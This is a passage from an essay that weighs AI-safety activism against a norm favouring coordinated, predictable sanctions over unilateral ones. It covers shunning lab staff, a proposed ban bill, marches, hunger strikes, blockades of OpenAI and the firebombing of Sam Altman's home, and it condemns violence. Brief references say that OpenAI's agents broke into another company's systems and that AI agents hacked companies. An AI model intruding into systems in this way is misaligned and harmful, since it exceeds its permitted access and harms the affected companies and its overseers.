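Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, faulted both Bensinger and Alexander in a comment on LessWrong. He said Bensinger had mixed up Anthropic's leaders with Open Philanthropy staff who thought quite differently, and had caricatured both groups. Alexander, he said, had mistaken sincere disagreement for a plot. Shlegeris thought some people at MIRI and PauseAI criticize other safety work in foolish ways, but do so because they really believe it is bad. He added that MIRI puts very little of its effort into attacking other advocates.

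Bensinger apologized for phrasing his criticism confusingly and making it sound harsher than he intended. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He tried to narrow his complaint to the people who deserved it, but every word he considered for them also covered people he liked, and anyone who wants to stigmatize "the AI industry" will have the same problem.

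Alexander wants AI development to slow down eventually. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, he said it wasn't yet time to slow down, but that people should start coordinating now because he expected an agreement to take a long time.

### Could a community adopt a shunning rule?

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander applied the norm to subcultures as well as whole societies, so it allows Miller to argue that people who fear AI should adopt a rule of shunning lab employees, but not one of his readers to start denouncing researchers at parties before anyone has adopted the rule.

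In practice, arguing that lab employees should be shamed is hard to separate from shaming them. If you argue on a forum they read that they deserve disgrace, you have already disgraced them a little. Alexander's comment rules suggest a rough boundary, since they would let Miller make his general case politely but not direct it at Barak or Drake.

Without an agreed rule, a researcher can't tell how to avoid being shamed. Miller condemns safety staff along with everyone else at the labs. Drake defends working on capabilities at Anthropic but thinks the same work elsewhere is probably quite bad. Others would blame a safety-minded person for refusing a lab job and leaving it to somebody careless. The researcher is in the same position as the woman in Alexander's example, who is caught between traditionalists and believers in free love. One of Miller's critics made a similar point sarcastically,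 saying that if it was now virtuous to declare people evil and ostracize them, he had a list of enemies too.

Nobody has adopted such a rule, and it isn't clear who could. Another critic told Miller that his "we" meant only the people who agreed with him. A reader replying to *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* quoted a survey in which 13% of EA Forum users wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence and 26% wanted a pause now. Even among these effective altruists, only 39% held either view, and some of them would presumably be unwilling to shun anyone.

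Suppose the organizers of an AI safety conference voted to exclude anyone who develops frontier models, starting next year, and published a clear definition of who that covers. That would be coordinated in Alexander's sense. Lab employees never accepted the rule, but a conference doesn't need the consent of the people it excludes. The vote wouldn't entitle members to harass researchers at home or pester their families, because the researchers never joined and the conference has no authority over the rest of their lives.

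Shunning is a harder case when the targets already belong to the community. In the argument after the Alexander–Bensinger exchange, one commenter claimed that more than half of the safety talent in effective altruism works at Anthropic. A rule to shun those people will probably fail if they get a vote. If they don't, it resembles the laws King called unjust because the people who had to obey them had no say in making them.

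Many lab employees also joined when the community was recommending those jobs. A rule that gives them a year to leave is predictable, but shaming them for having joined punishes them for following the community's advice.

People who take a community's money may owe it more than others do. In 2025 several researchers left Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. A commenter on the EA Forum asked whether people who benefit from the AI safety community's funding and reputation are obliged not to do things that most of its informed members consider harmful. The commenter thought any obligation had limits, and noted that one of the founders had always been open about his unusual views. A funder could settle the question in advance by adding a condition to its grants, which researchers could accept or refuse.

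In the first reply to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a commenter suggested another way to bind people who never joined. He accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. He argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because it defended norms the king had violated, regardless of whether Parliament was itself part of the state. AI labs' published safety commitments are also norms of this kind, so if a lab breaks one, critics can condemn it under a rule it wrote itself.

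## Which protests against AI labs does the norm allow?

Activists who want to stop the labs have lobbied, marched, fasted and chained doors shut, and in April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Alexander's two reasons for preferring coordinated meanness give two tests for an action: whether the people affected can foresee and avoid it, and whether many people had to agree before it happened. A protest that neither hurts nor coerces anyone doesn't have to pass either test.

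### Lobbying for a ban

Activists' most coercive demand, a ban on superintelligent AI, is the easiest to justify under the norm, as long as they ask a legislature for it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill hasn't passed, so it doesn't yet compel anyone. It needs a majority in both houses of Congress, and if it passed, the labs could read the law and obey it.

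That wouldn't make the bill wise. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that it would criminalize today's AI. If so, it may be a bad law, but a lab could still comply with it. Alexander would object more if the bill were vague, because a lab that couldn't tell whether its next model counts as a precursor wouldn't know how to avoid punishment, just like a man who can't tell which remark will get him beaten up.

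### Marches and walkouts

PauseAI says it organizes protests, petitions, policy advocacy and public education, and it condemns violence, intimidation and harassment. Holly Elmore says she expelled the founders of Stop AI from her group because they wanted to use illegal tactics.

The lawful protests were tiny until recently. Only two people came to the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning and news of AI agents hacking companies, tens of thousands signed up within days. A PauseAI rally in London on November 21 drew around 1,000 people, and the group called it its largest so far (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Two weeks later, hundreds joined a march to Downing Street organized by the climate group Extinction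 Rebellion and the campaign Pull The Plug UK.

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions founded in August 2026, organized a national walkout in the United States on October 20. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, where protesters demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Local turnout was modest, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026), dozens of students at one New York campus.

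The norm allows all of this, however few people turn up, because two dozen people asking Congress for a freeze can't impose one themselves.

A protest can be legal and still break the norm, as Westboro's funeral pickets did. The December marchers in London carried giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is a mild form of shaming, but famous executives can expect to be mocked. A lawful picket outside a junior researcher's house would be much closer to what Westboro did. A rally at a lab's front door falls somewhere between, depending largely on whether the signs criticize the company or the people walking past.

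### Hunger strikes

In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge AI's existential risks and call for an end to its development, but Amodei never responded. Other activists fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

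It's hard to say whether the norm covers Reichstadter's hunger strike, and Alexander's examples don't settle the question. A hunger striker physically hurts only himself, so perhaps there is no meanness to coordinate. But he also pressures someone else to do as he asks or be blamed for a death. If that pressure counts as coercion, the strike fails both tests, because Amodei could foresee the blame but avoid it only by giving in, as with any threat, and Reichstadter didn't need anyone else's agreement to begin. The pressure was weak, though, since Amodei ignored it for a month.

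### Blockades

Stop AI says its members twice blocked an entrance to OpenAI and once blocked the road outside in the fall of 2024. The best-documented blockade was on February 22, 2025. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* says protesters chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

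Chaining OpenAI's door shut fails both tests. A handful of people made the decision, and OpenAI's staff couldn't know which day they would find the door locked. While the door was chained, Stop AI was enforcing a ban that no legislature had passed. PauseAI says that most people already want a pause in advanced AI development, but people can want a pause without wanting any group that fears a company to be able to lock its doors.

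A blockade also differs from a lunch-counter sit-in, where the protesters broke the rule they thought unjust. Stop AI's members presumably don't object to the law against trespass, which they broke to stop other people from working.

The protesters acted openly and without violence, and they stayed to face the police, which is much of what King and Rawls asked of people who break the law. Rawls also wanted ordinary appeals to have failed first. It is harder to argue that they had failed by early 2025, when the campaign for a ban was still new.

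One of the protesters, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026. She told Gazetteer SF that her lawyer would argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyer had also subpoenaed Altman to testify about the danger, but the court quashed the subpoena. The necessity defense fits the norm well because it is a published exception to the law, and a defendant who relies on it asks the wider group to approve what she did, though only afterwards.

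The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She could have gone to jail for a year, and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, reports that Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days and was expected to serve seven. She began serving the sentence on August 14. Her punishment passes both of Alexander's tests, because the laws were public and the police had told her how to avoid being cited. Passing those tests doesn't make the punishment just, and the human rights group that published Khan's article condemned it.

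Democracy Now! (2026) reported that Kaufmyn is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting AI development. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reported that Reichstadter had already spent time in custody for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. A third defendant, Sam Kirchner, missed a hearing in November 2025. He disappeared after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. At a livestreamed press conference an hour before she was due in court, Kaufmyn pleaded with him on camera to get in touch.

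Other groups have since broken the law. In August 2026, more than 30 students protesting about jobs, water use and political influence occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. The occupation lasted two hours, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, and police arrested 13 people. The protest was still unilateral, but a crowd in a lobby may coerce people less than a chain on the only door they can use.

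### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities said hatred of AI had motivated the attack. Two days later, police arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near the house.

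The norm plainly forbids the firebombing, because Altman had no way to see it coming and one person could do it without anyone else's agreement. It forbids the beating in a dark alley for the same reasons.

In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and said the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and stopped a moderator from deleting his messages when it realized that investigators might need them.

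The statement also argues that organized, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, and Alexander would probably like it, but one case is weak evidence either way. If the charges are true, two years on PauseAI's server didn't restrain this man, though he barely took part, posting only 34 messages in that time.

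### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack, partly to answer people who said beliefs like his justify violence. He never names Alexander in it.

Yudkowsky begins with a remark by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that the government raises all its taxes at gunpoint, because anyone who keeps refusing to pay will end up in jail, or shot while trying to escape. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks most people are right to distinguish a tax collector from a bandit. Lawful force comes from a short list of sources, such as a country or a city, whose rules a person can learn. The rules may still be terrible, but a peasant who has to surrender two-thirds of his harvest for very little in return at least knows how to avoid being killed.

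The law Yudkowsky wants is an international treaty. Countries would gather the expensive chips that run large AI systems into a limited number of datacenters and supervise their use. If a country built a secret datacenter and diplomacy failed, the others would destroy it with conventional weapons. He spells this out because he thinks wars often start when one side doesn't foresee what will make the other fight. Critics have accused him of wanting to bomb datacenters. He replies that he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, which he considers nothing like an individual carrying out a truck bombing.

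The norm doesn't clearly settle whether that airstrike would be acceptable. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which would know exactly what would trigger an attack and how to prevent one. But North Korea might never have signed the treaty, and on the best reading of Alexander, a group may make rules only for its own members. Yudkowsky thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is everyone's business, which makes the whole world the relevant group. That's a reasonable answer if he is right about the danger, but any alliance that wanted to attack a non-member could give the same answer.

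#### Why he thinks violence would fail

Yudkowsky also argues that individual violence couldn't stop AI, whether or not it was moral. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Researchers are all working on the same problem, so if one of them died, somebody else would make another advance a few months later. Preventing one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler, but he thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death.

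So it makes no difference how desperate someone is. Yudkowsky asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. No degree of certainty would be enough, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

A reader objected that "slightly later" could matter a lot. If Google were ahead, closing its lab might give people months to pass a law or make AI safer. Another replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for global action, but political violence makes that harder. This seems right, and it narrows Yudkowsky's claim. Slowing a single lab may well be useful, but firebombs are a bad way to do it because they alienate the people whose votes a treaty needs.

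Another reader was uneasy that so much of the argument rests on results, which raises the question of whether terrorism would be fine if it worked. Yudkowsky has said it wouldn't be. The reader suspected, but wasn't sure, that the ordinary rules still apply in a crisis because that is when people most need to be able to trust each other. Alexander's norm provides a reason of this kind. Someone who attacks whomever he judges dangerous makes everybody less safe, including people he'd never attack, because they can't know whom he'll judge dangerous.

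#### When the state is the unpredictable one

The commenter who cited Parliament's war against Charles I as a defense of norms the king had broken also argued that a state that depends on preventing its subjects from trusting one another will itself use force unpredictably. He said some people with nowhere to appeal would then defend themselves. He thought we shouldn't even hope that sane, thoughtful people would refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

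A reader in Russia made the first point more concrete. He said Russian law defines crimes such as fraud and extremism so broadly that everyone is guilty of something, which lets officials punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law. Such force doesn't meaningfully pass either of Alexander's tests, even though it comes from a state with statutes and courts.

These are good objections to treating "lawful" and "predictable" as the same thing, but they are a much weaker justification for attacking an AI executive in California. A man with a firebomb represents only himself, unlike Parliament, which could claim to speak for a large part of the country. American activists can also still lobby, sue and vote, even if they keep losing.

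#### Does alarming talk invite violence?

Altman responded to the attack with a blog post asking people to tone down their rhetoric about AI, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Some critics go further and call warnings about extinction "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that will eventually provoke some unstable listener to violence.

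Yudkowsky replies that a movement's leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, and that leaders who fear extinction do ask. They can't always succeed, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. If nobody could discuss a danger that a madman might react to, the madman would control public debate. He adds that whether a belief might tempt someone to violence doesn't affect whether it's true.

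Alexander's contrast between the skinheads' beatings and their petition supports Yudkowsky here. But some warnings fit the norm better than others. "This technology could kill everyone, so Congress should ban it" gives a frightened listener something lawful to do, while "These people are murdering your children" gives him people to target.

### Does protest work?

Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. He doesn't say which statistics, and several readers asked which ones he meant. One of those readers, who had reviewed the research a few months earlier, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work, 80% confident that violent ones don't, and only 40% confident that violence backfires.

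Much of his confidence came from a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled laboratory experiments. Participants read news articles about violent or peaceful protests, real or invented, and rated how favorably they viewed the cause. Peaceful protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Violent protest changed support by −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. These experiments suggest that violence doesn't help much, but they don't show that it hurts.

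Opinions expressed in experiments may not turn into votes, so Omar Wasow's (2020) study of voting and Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 is useful. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. To isolate the effect of violence, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after King's assassination, because rain keeps people off the streets but shouldn't otherwise affect how they vote in November. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9% toward the Republicans. This is better evidence of a backfire than the experiments provide, though it comes from one country in an unusual year.

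One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distrusted the whole literature. He argued that few scholars want to write a paper showing that violence works, and few reviewers want to approve one. He also thought the experiments missed that a successful violent movement can frighten people out of calling it violent. These are fair reasons to be less sure that violence fails, but they aren't evidence that it works.

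The reviewer defended his numbers by saying that a single flawless study with a p-value of 0.049 should shift your odds by about five to one. That oversimplifies, because the shift also depends on how large an effect you expected. He was more cautious about movements that mix peaceful and violent tactics. He guessed that purely peaceful movements do best, but knew of no good direct evidence. This comparison matters most here because PauseAI marches in the same cities where others chain doors.

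The European campaign against genetically modified crops was a mixture of this kind. Some campaigners petitioned and marched, while others tore up fields. In 1999 Greenpeace activists cut down a crop of modified maize in Norfolk, England, and a jury later acquitted them of criminal damage. The European Union approved no new modified crops between about 1998 and 2004. Protesters clearly helped bring this about, but it's hard to tell which of their tactics mattered, or how much was due to mad cow disease, which had already made Europeans distrust what officials told them about food.

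The campaigners also had an easier task than people who want to ban superintelligence. Europe could keep modified crops out of its own fields regardless of what American farmers planted, but if Yudkowsky is right, a European ban on superintelligence wouldn't protect Europeans from a system built in Texas.
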